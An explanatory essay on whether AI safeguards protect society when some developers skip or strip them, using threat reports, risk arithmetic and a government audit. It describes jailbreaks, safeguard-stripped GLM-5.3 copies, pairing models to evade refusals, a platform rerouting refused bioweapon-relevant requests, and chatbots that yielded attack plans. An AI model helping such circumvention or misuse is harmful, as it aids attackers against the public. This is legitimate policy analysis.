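# Protection from AI safety techniques that developers can ignore, omit or copy

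## What must be true for a safety technique to protect society?

An AI safety technique is a method meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm, whether through misuse or by its own behaviour. Developers, the companies and groups that build AI systems, can for example keep dangerous material out of the data a system learns from, train the system to refuse certain requests, or watch customers' accounts for signs of abuse. A technique affects only the systems that someone applies it to. The protection it gives society therefore depends partly on people who have never heard of it or do not want to use it.

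### The second-system argument

*The second system problem*, by the pseudonymous blogger dynomight, illustrates the difficulty with a story about two people. A careful woman solves the very hard problem of making an AI that would never hurt anyone, or build another AI that could. When she turns it on, it is harmless. Her neighbour sees how good it is and decides to build one too, but he is sloppy and gets the safety part wrong. His AI kills everybody, even though hers works as intended.

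For the sake of argument, dynomight grants the story's two premises, that AI much more intelligent than people is dangerous by default and that careful work can make it safe. Even then, protecting society requires both knowing how to build a safe AI and permanently stopping everyone else from building an unsafe one. Regulation, secrecy, limits on hardware or worldwide surveillance might stop them, but research on making AI safe doesn't provide any of these measures, and dynomight suspects they may be harder to achieve than safe AI itself.

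The essay builds openly on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among so many people, a few would use such a weapon regardless of the harm to themselves. He therefore hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world acquires far stronger policing and global governance. In the essay, dynomight replaces the bomber with a careless programmer, so disaster no longer requires anyone to want it.

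dynomight considers whether a careful person's AI could be a "guardian" that protects everyone from a careless person's AI. The problem dynomight finds is that many safety proposals restrict an AI by limiting its abilities, having it only follow orders or answer questions, or cutting it off from the outside world, and a rival without those restrictions would beat a guardian that had them. The guardian could then work only if it had orders to stop anyone else from building an AI, if its head start were so long that no rival ever caught up, or if making it safe happened not to make it less effective.

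### Models, weights and two kinds of risk

In practice, the neighbour can often download a system instead of having to build his own, as he does in the story. A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers, adjusted during training, that turn a request into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Copying them costs almost nothing compared with training a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by experts from many countries.

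Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let users access the model only through a service, as Anthropic does with Claude. Developers of open-weight models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek with its R1, let anyone download the weights. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo a release, because nobody can recall the copies. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights, though no confirmed public case was known as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable models, depending on the ability, and links powerful open-weight models to many incidents of misuse.

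In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) distinguish two classes of large-scale risk that a safety technique might reduce. Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm; their example is a chatbot user who wants to learn how to make a biological weapon. Accident risk is the risk of harm that nobody intended, for instance from a system that pursues a goal no person would want and deceives people along the way.

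dynomight's story is about an accident, while most of the evidence on safeguards concerns misuse, and the two respond differently to a gap in protection. A would-be attacker goes looking for the unprotected model. Nobody goes looking for an accident, so the danger there depends on how many people run poorly protected systems and what they let those systems do. Some of them will not know that theirs is poorly protected. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that further training on ordinary, harmless data can wear away a model's safety training without anyone intending it. If the original developer then finds a flaw and publishes a fix, the people running copies may never install it.

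### Where safeguards sit and who can switch them off

A safeguard is a safety technique that stops or hinders harmful use of a model. Where a safeguard is placed largely determines who can remove it. The last row of the table lists defences that serve the same purpose without acting on any model.

| Where the safeguard sits | Example | Who can switch it off in a closed model | Who can switch it off once the weights are public |
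|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving out texts that teach dangerous biology | The developer, by training again with the texts included | Nobody at the flick of a switch; a user has to supply the missing knowledge |
| Trained behaviour | Refusing to help make a weapon | The developer | Anyone able to retrain or edit a copy |
| Filters around the model | A separate program that blocks harmful requests and answers | The company that runs the service | Anyone who runs a copy, by not installing the filter |
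| Access rules | Identity checks, account monitoring, bans | The company that runs the service | Anyone who runs a copy, since no account stands in the way |
| Defences outside AI | DNA suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences | The suppliers, or the authorities that oversee them | The same suppliers and authorities |

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which has an interest in releasing weights. They openly acknowledge that a developer who releases weights gives up some safeguards. Identity checks, filters on a service and oversight of where a model runs all require the developer to control access to the model, and publishing the weights ends that control.

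Filtering the training data gives the longest-lasting protection, because a user cannot reactivate an ability that the model never learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences that developers add after training. However, filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and it can also remove some useful abilities. Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool.

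Trained refusals are more exposed. Even in a closed model, users can sometimes get round them with a "jailbreak", a request worded so that the model complies against its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The developer of a closed model can study the jailbreak, retrain the model and ban the account, and every user then gets the repaired version. But someone who has edited a downloaded copy to remove the safeguard never has to get past it again.

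Screening DNA orders works regardless of which AI model the customer consulted, if any. Defences like this, which don't depend on AI developers, are attractive to anyone who expects some developers to be careless, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence of how well most such defences work against harms that involve AI.

### How protection fails

Sometimes a developer leaves the safety technique out. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, of the most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The testers gave each tool a picture of a woman and a plain six-word request to make her topless. Seven of the top nine complied, and only 3% of the tools that the group audited had any moderation. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT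 refuse such requests, so methods of refusal exist and work well enough for widely used products, but the people who uploaded the unmoderated tools did not use them. Gemini's refusal therefore protects a woman only if the person making the request gives up or turns to an equally strict tool.

In other cases the developer applies the technique, but somebody removes it from a copy of the model. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine its model GLM-5.3 before wider release, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. In November 2026 Stokel-Walker (2026), writing in the newsletter *Transformer*, found versions of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face without their safeguards. The uploader of one version advertised that it refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face had taken down another version from the same uploader, one marketed for cyberattacks, but left this one up.

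In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. That number is a poor measure of harm, because plenty of people presumably want such models for harmless reasons. A developer of software for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that a model without them is just an answering machine. But criminals increasingly run malicious services on these models, according to earlier research cited in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Few users need any skill because, as Tse and colleagues observe, one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run as it is.

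A technique can also work as designed and still do harm, if the developer using it is malicious. Guest and colleagues give the example of a totalitarian government whose AI system reliably does what the government intends, including mass surveillance. Methods that make an AI follow its developer's intentions would make that system more useful to the government and less likely to go wrong, which they call the bad principal problem. The example is hypothetical, unlike the undressing tools and the stripped copies of GLM-5.3. Spreading a technique more widely, the usual remedy when careless developers leave it out, does harm when a malicious developer is eager to have it.

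### Two rival claims

On one view, society is only as safe as the least protected model. In the case of misuse, this is because an attacker needs only one model that will help, and will pick that one. George Kurtz, who heads the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that frontier capability was now "available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Some developers partly accept this view of their own work, and Google has written that its mitigations protect society effectively only if other developers match them. If this view is right, a developer that spends heavily on safeguards while a comparable model circulates without any is mostly protecting its own reputation.

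The opposing view is that every safeguard prevents some harm, because many attackers lack the skill or patience to remove it, or do not know where to find a model without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that a motivated person can still find a model after a hosting site deletes it, but calls deletion a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, similarly told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is some way from handing the finished product to everyone. Bostrom also thinks that partial measures, such as checks on laboratory staff and tighter control of DNA synthesis, could protect against some dangerous inventions, and he says that his hypothesis does not mean civilisation is doomed.

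How much protection partial adoption provides depends on how dangerous each unprotected system is. Suppose ten developers each run a system with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If nine of them adopt a perfect safety technique, it falls to 10%, so incomplete adoption still greatly reduces the risk. Now suppose instead that any unprotected system is certain to cause a catastrophe, as in dynomight's story. Then a catastrophe happens even if nine of the ten developers adopt the technique. With misuse, the chances are no longer independent, because some of the people refused by the nine protected models will try the tenth, which increases its risk.

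The amount of harm a single incident can do also matters. Bostrom compares two imaginary weapons, each of which takes a team of five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a germ that kills billions after a single release, one team is enough to devastate civilisation. A safeguard that stopped nine teams in ten would save many cities from the bomb, but it would help against the germ only if no tenth team existed or something else stopped that team.

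## Do safeguards still help if one developer leaves them out?

For misuse, the claim that society is only as safe as its least protected model assumes that the attackers stopped by a safeguard all move to a model without safeguards and succeed there. If they do, the safeguard achieved nothing, but if some of them give up or have less success with the other model, it prevented some harm.

### The substitution argument

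Suppose two models are equally able to help with a certain crime, and only one of them has safeguards. The argument that those safeguards are pointless has three steps:

1. A determined attacker who cannot get help from the protected model uses the unprotected one instead.
2. The unprotected model helps the attacker as much as the protected model would have done without its safeguards.
3. The attacker therefore does the same harm either way.

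If this is right, once an equally capable model without safeguards is available, adding safeguards to another model is useless and removing them is harmless. Some leading developers have used the claim about removal to justify policies that let them relax a safeguard when a rival releases a comparable model without it. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that publishing a model's weights adds very little risk if the model only offers abilities that people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

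Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine the argument most fully in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. They grant that the argument sounds reasonable, since a company may well ask why it should pay for safeguards that do not make the world noticeably safer. But they point out that even if a competitor's unprotected model is equally capable, removing safeguards leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about that model, can easily switch to it, and get no extra help from using two unprotected models together. They rate the first two conditions "questionable" and the third "unlikely", judgements they support more with reasons than with data.

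### Do the conditions hold?

Attackers may not know which model would help them most, partly because information about a model's dangerous abilities is not always public. Williams and colleagues suggest that some will use the best-known model, even if a more obscure one is more capable. If so, a company that dropped the safeguards on its famous model because an obscure one had none would be helping people who would never have found the obscure one. This protection is fragile, though, because someone could direct thousands of people to the obscure model with one widely read forum post.

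The same researchers think switching is probably easy in most cases. The main exception is switching from a closed model, which works in a web browser, to an open-weight model, which attackers have to run themselves. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, also note that a lack of expertise or computing power can keep people from using a model whose weights are public. Ready-made criminal services reduce both obstacles.

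In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired capable models that refuse harmful requests with weaker models that mostly comply. Many harmful projects combine difficult work that is harmless in itself with a harmful part that is fairly easy. The capable model can do the harmless work without breaking any of its rules, and the weaker model can do the rest. On one set of programming tasks, one such pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model managed more than about 3% alone. The benefit was much smaller for another weak model, which improved only from 25% to 31%. An AI model wrote the tasks and another graded the answers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding of a large increase.

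This result undermines the substitution argument, because the capable model clearly gave attackers help that the unprotected one could not. But the capable model's refusals did not prevent the harm, since nobody asked it for anything harmful. Williams and colleagues infer that an attacker would gain from having two unprotected models with different strengths. That seems plausible, although Jones and colleagues always used one model that refuses harmful requests.

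The argument also holds only if the two models are equally capable, which is hard to establish. Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed the capability threshold at which its policy required stricter safeguards, and a company knows much less about a rival's model. Williams and colleagues explain that the rival's published test results may exaggerate its model's ability or come from tests that aren't comparable, and that some safeguards are invisible from outside. A company that overestimates its rival's model, or overlooks some of its safeguards, will wrongly conclude that it can relax its own. Competitive pressure makes these mistakes more likely, because relaxing safeguards saves money.

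### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the share of attackers who switch. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to commit some crime with the help of AI. An attempt succeeds 10% of the time with an unprotected model and 1% of the time with a protected one. Everyone starts on the protected model, and then a share *s* of the attempts moves to the unprotected model. This movement is an example of displacement, in which a blocked attacker turns to another model, method or target. The number of successes a year is

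1000 × (0.10*s* + 0.01(1 − *s*)) = 10 + 90*s*.

Without any safeguards there would be 100 successes, so the safeguards prevent the difference.

| Share of attempts that switch | Successes a year | Successes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 90 |
| 30% | 37 | 63 |
| 90% | 91 | 9 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

The substitution argument applies only to the last row. Even if nine in ten attempts move to a model without safeguards, the safeguards prevent nine crimes a year, though a developer might reasonably wonder whether that justifies the cost.

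The results depend heavily on the assumption that all attackers are equally skilled, but those who switch are probably more skilled than those who give up. Suppose the 300 attempts that switch in the second row come from skilled attackers, who succeed 25% of the time with an unprotected model, giving 75 successes. If the total without safeguards is still 100, the other 700 attempts would have produced 25 successes, and the safeguards cut these to 2.5. The yearly total is then about 78 instead of 37, although the same share of attempts switched. Counting the attackers a safeguard stops therefore overstates its benefit if most of them are unskilled.

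Other changes to the assumptions make safeguards more useful. If the unprotected model is less capable and its users succeed only 5% of the time, there are 50 successes even when every attacker switches to it, half as many as without safeguards. If the developer of the protected model drops its safeguards, and attackers who use both models together succeed 12% of the time, there are 20 more successes a year, even if every attacker was already using the unprotected model. The example also fixes the number of attempts at 1,000. If a famous and helpful model led people to make another 500, with the usual 10% success rate, there would be 150 successes.

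### When one success is a catastrophe

With a weapon like Bostrom's imaginary germ, the most important question is whether anyone succeeds at all. If successes occur independently and λ (lambda) is the expected number over some period, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. The table applies the 63% reduction from the case where 30% of attempts switch.

| Expected successes without safeguards | Expected successes with safeguards | Chance of catastrophe without | Chance of catastrophe with |
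|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 9.5% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 1.11 | 95% | 67% |
| 30 | 11.1 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

When successes are rare, the safeguards reduce the chance of catastrophe by almost the same proportion as the expected number of successes. When successes are common, the safeguards barely matter, because preventing most of 30 successes still leaves plenty. The middle row is harder to judge because the chance of catastrophe falls by 28 percentage points, compared with 6 in the top row, but is still two in three.

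The rows can also describe the same danger over different lengths of time. An expected 0.1 successes a year adds up to 3 over thirty years, so safeguards that look excellent over one year look mediocre over thirty. They lengthen the average wait for the first catastrophe from 10 years to 27. That delay is very valuable if people use it to develop vaccines or other defences, but much less so if nothing else changes.

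These figures also assume that the successes are independent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no current model helps enough for anyone to succeed, and a 10% chance that models do help enough and the expected number of successes is 3. The chance of catastrophe without safeguards is again 9.5%, but the 63% reduction now lowers it only to 6.7%, because if models do help enough, several people are likely to succeed. Partial safeguards protect less than the simple formula implies if attackers mostly succeed or fail together.

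### Accidents

The substitution argument is much weaker for accidents, since nobody seeks them out. Williams and colleagues give the examples of chatbots that offer bad health advice or assist a suicide attempt. Such harm grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected system. Suppose a careless chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people. If a rival with 40 million users became equally careless, it would harm another 400, so the rival's safeguards are no less valuable because the first company is careless.

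The risk also grows with the number of unsafe systems. If two systems each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped systems might make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code and strategies. This is speculation, but it would raise the overall risk above the sum of the systems' separate risks.

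A second system might also add less than its own 1% to the total risk. AI researcher David Krueger acknowledges in his post *marginal risk is bs* that developers use similar technology, so their risks are not independent. If both systems would escape because of exactly the same flaw, the chance that at least one escapes stays at 1%. The extra risk is also small when disaster is already likely. One reader replied to Krueger with a scenario in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of doing so. With two developers the chance of disaster is 86.4%, and a third raises it by less than 3 percentage points, to 89.3%.

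Krueger accepts the arithmetic but does not think it excuses the third developer. He compares AI companies to a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its conduct would still be unacceptable if another laboratory were equally careless. Williams and colleagues make a similar point with a worker who develops a fatal disease after working at five asbestos mines, when the dust from any two would have been enough to cause it. Each owner could say that precautions at their mine alone would not have prevented the disease. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death they all helped cause.

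### Weakest links, sums and best shots

A stable climate is what economists call a public good: nobody can be kept from enjoying it, and one person's enjoyment does not use it up. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains why companies may supply too little AI safety. Each company pays for its own safety measures, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Each can also "free ride" by leaving the expense to others and sharing in the benefit.

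The harm from free riding depends on how contributions combine. The usual assumption is that they add up, but *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, society gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as the largest contributor provides, as when many people try for one prize that would benefit everyone. The table applies the rules to three AI developers whose safety efforts measure 9, 9 and 1.

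| Rule | Society's protection | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 1 | Misuse, if every blocked attacker switches; accidents, if one careless system makes disaster nearly certain |
| Sum | 19 | Misuse, if blocked attackers give up; accidents that grow with the number of users |
| Best shot | 9 | The discovery of a safety technique that anyone can then use |

If a careful developer increases its effort from 9 to 10, protection improves under the sum and best-shot rules but not under the weakest-link rule. Many real cases fall between these rules. In the worked example, misuse moves from the sum rule towards the weakest-link rule as a larger share of attackers switch. Catastrophic accidents follow the weakest-link rule only when one careless system is almost sure to cause a disaster, as in dynomight's story. When each system's risk is smaller, the total risk is close to the sum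 of the individual risks.

The best-shot rule applies to knowledge of how to make a model safer, because one laboratory's discovery is enough to inform everyone. How much protection follows depends on who uses the discovery, so one of the other rules applies to protection.

Hirshleifer also reached the encouraging-sounding conclusion that people should free ride less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, because nobody else can make up for a person who shirks, and that person suffers the consequences too. People should free ride more under the best-shot rule, since one contributor's success is enough for all. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed these predictions.

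AI developers can't be relied on to behave as well as this suggests. Hirshleifer's reasoning applies to people who want the public good and can see that their own effort is essential to it. A developer who thinks the danger is imaginary won't see their effort as essential, and an attacker wants the harm to happen. Uncertainty about how much effort is enough also makes cooperation harder. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports laboratory experiments in which people were asked to contribute to a public good that required a minimum level of contributions, but weren't told exactly what that level was. The uncertainty was particularly damaging under the weakest-link rule. Developers are in a similar position, because nobody knows how much safety work an advanced AI system needs.

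### Marginal and absolute risk

The substitution argument is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. Absolute risk is the total from all sources. Developers often prefer to estimate marginal risk because the absolute probability of a rare catastrophe is hard to measure. Marginal risk is also a sensible measure of whether a particular release makes matters worse, but the result depends on the baseline, and developers do not agree on one.

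Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose that, in the worked example, the 1,000 attempts would produce 5 successes without modern AI. The first unprotected model raises this to 100, so its marginal risk is 95 successes a year. If a second, identical model then appears and the substitution argument holds, the second model's marginal risk is also 95 against the pre-AI baseline but zero against the post-AI baseline.

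Williams and colleagues list other baselines in use, including human performance, the company's own previous model, the world at an earlier date and a competitor's model. They find the comparison with a competitor unusual, remarking that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a rival had killed more passengers. The comparative test in European transport rules requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, whereas a developer that compares itself with a careless rival uses the worst current practice as its standard.

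Kapoor and colleagues proposed a more careful way to estimate the marginal risk of open-weight models. An analyst should:

1. describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
2. establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models;
3. identify the existing defences;
4. look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm;
5. consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition;
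6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of seven earlier studies of misuse were incomplete when checked against this list. On their own, those six could not show that open-weight models had increased the risk to society, though their gaps did not make them wrong.

They also assessed two cases and reached opposite conclusions. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had other tools, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used open-weight models this way. By late 2026, somebody was offering a copy of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards specifically for cyberattacks, so an analyst would now have to collect the evidence again.

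Kapoor and colleagues found that open-weight models posed a considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people, even though people had long made such images with Photoshop. Users could adapt the models to produce images of a particular person, and once someone had shared an adapted model, people without any skill could use it. The harm grew because the models were so much easier to use than Photoshop.

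Another weakness of a post-AI baseline is that it shifts with each release. If each new release increases the number of successful crimes by 5% compared with the models already available, every developer can call its own contribution small, but after ten releases, 100 successes a year will have become 163. The companies know about this problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls it "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Krueger adds that a developer can make its marginal risk look smaller without slowing down, by releasing models more often with a smaller improvement each time.

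The Frontier Model Forum makes a reasonable case against fixing the baseline permanently, arguing that a developer held to a standard from 2023 could fall behind less careful rivals and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. But counting competitors' models in the baseline is also dangerous, especially if a developer includes models it only expects them to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so. The same paper recommends expressing added risk as an amount of harm instead of a percentage. Heart attacks kill vastly more people than sharks do, so if both death tolls rose by 5%, nearly all the extra deaths would be from heart attacks.

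Some industries avoid a moving baseline by setting an absolute limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. An aircraft maker has to meet that limit even if its competitors sell unsafe planes. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, which don't specify how likely harm is or how much of it is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the absolute risk could rise without anyone noticing, because there are many different baselines and no shared limit on the total.

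## What do attackers do when a safeguard stops them?

The worked example used invented values for *s*, the share of attempts that switch to an unprotected model, because nobody has measured it well for AI. The evidence consists of cases in which companies caught people misusing their models, tests of how hard safeguards are to defeat, and trials of how much the models help. Criminologists have studied displacement in ordinary crime for decades and have much better data.

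### People caught misusing AI

The largest recent collection of cases is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and weapons development. Anthropic warns that these few dozen cases are its most notable and novel ones, not typical ones. By comparison, the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

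The cases in threat reports are a biased sample, mostly of attackers who kept trying on a monitored service. Someone who gives up after one refusal rarely becomes a case study, and the company can no longer see someone who moves to a model on their own computer. The reports can therefore show that attackers sometimes switch, but not how often. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and each has an interest in appearing vigilant.

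OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a clear example of switching. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the politician who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. One refusal was never likely to stop the wider programme, which had at least hundreds of staff and ran Chinese open-weight models on its own computers.

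The campaign achieved little anyway. The YouTube videos OpenAI found had at most four views each, and the most-viewed meme had 108. According to the user, social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Those removals probably did more to limit the harm than ChatGPT's refusal did.

The refusal did have one useful effect, but only because the user came back. OpenAI learned about the campaign and many earlier ones because the user kept asking ChatGPT to edit reports on them. If the refusal had driven the user away for good, the campaign would have continued and OpenAI would have known less about it.

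According to Anthropic, Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, wanted to train its own model on a leading American model's answers to hacking problems, a form of distillation. It first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. Although this is Anthropic's account of a competitor, it is unusually direct evidence that attackers compare safeguards and choose models accordingly. Anthropic could have closed off the Opus 4.6 route without anyone else's cooperation, since that model was its own.

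Other attackers kept using the same model and accepted less than they had asked for. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic, who used Claude to run a propaganda operation through a local radio station, asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used stories attributed to anonymous sources instead. The propaganda continued, but the refusal may have spared some people from arrest or worse. This benefit would not show up in a count of operations that continued after a refusal.

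Safeguards can also work too late. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built simulation software that ran without Claude, so it could keep using that software after the ban.

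### Why some attackers stay with protected models

Some attackers choose protected models even when they have other options, which suggests that unprotected models are less useful to them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons for fake social media accounts. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and the groups could have used Chinese models with much less trouble. Similarly, a Chinese defence researcher in Anthropic's collection used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences while also running a model on an internal network.

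OpenAI says it cannot determine why the two groups chose an American model. Perhaps ChatGPT did the job better, in which case stricter safeguards would have hindered the groups even if they had switched to another model. Or perhaps its safeguards rarely stopped them. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, but it produced many of the other comments and images that the groups requested. The cases are compatible with both explanations, which have opposite implications for the value of safeguards.

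Many operations already use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write instructions that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. An attacker with accounts at several companies can quickly switch from one model to another.

Some attackers could also do without AI. In late 2025, OpenAI still found that attackers mostly added AI to old methods to work faster, and did not gain new offensive abilities from its models. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a sham research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, produced much of its published research themselves. If every AI company had refused to help, the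 centre would have lost some fake documents and some speed, but it could have kept publishing.

This is less true of hacking, where attackers have come to depend much more on AI. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware that used AI to change its behaviour while it ran. In May 2026, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of AI as industrial in scale. That month Google also announced that it had found an attacker with a tool for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and that it believed AI had helped develop the tool. This was the first such case it had found. The attacker had planned to use the tool widely, but Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this.

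Anthropic reports that one French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, mostly in Europe, and broke into at least 14 of them. It says such a campaign would have required many skilled people a year earlier. A safeguard hinders a lone attacker like this far more than a propaganda office with hundreds of staff, provided that the next-best model is noticeably worse.

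Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or its more restricted Mythos models in the period, apart from one case of distillation. Strong safeguards may be one reason, and the Z.AI case supports this explanation. But the models were also newer, Mythos was not open to the public, and the count excludes any misuse Anthropic did not detect.

### Biological research on Claude

In the same collection, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believes no company had previously published such evidence about its own service. The scientists worked at real institutions, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. Such research can lead to vaccines and medicines as well as weapons, so a company often cannot tell from a request which purpose the research serves.

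The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology filter blocked a grant application for work on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The researchers wanted to make the virus spread more easily and better evade immunity. The application presented the work as civilian but placed it at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated the blocked request and found an unauthorised platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where the company does not offer it.

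The platform's developer knew that refusals annoyed the scientists and had already set up the platform to send a competitor's model any request that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind the platform, and informed the affected AI companies and the authorities. The operator regained access within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if a question Claude normally rejected was sent to Claude. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

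Switching usually takes each attacker some time and effort. Here one developer made the switch once for dozens of scientists, who may not have noticed which model answered them. For users of such a platform, *s* is close to 100%. The safeguard's effect then depends on how much worse the other company's model was, which Anthropic does not report.

The second case turned out better. A researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mainly routine assistance with data analysis and study design. The filters displaced the researcher to less capable models, as in the variation on the worked example where the unprotected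 model succeeds only half as often.

In the other three cases, the filter hardly intervened. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filter allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and one told it to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed the filter mainly to keep novices from making known biological weapons, not to stop experts from investigating new molecules.

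Anthropic concludes that a filter alone cannot separate good uses from bad ones in expert biology, and that companies should offer abilities in this area only to users whose identity and institution they have checked. The disclosure supports the first claim well. It is harder to say whether identity checks would work better, since the people in these cases had already made some effort to hide who they were.

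Five cases give little indication of how common such research is. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### An audit of four chatbots

Audits have an advantage over threat reports because auditors can decide in advance what to attempt and then record what happens. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and in November it published the results as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two of the chatbots gave information for a bombing intended to kill many people, and the other two for attacks on the electricity grid. Each resulting plan included details such as a target, a time and a method, and took less than 12 hours to produce. GAO used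 research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible.

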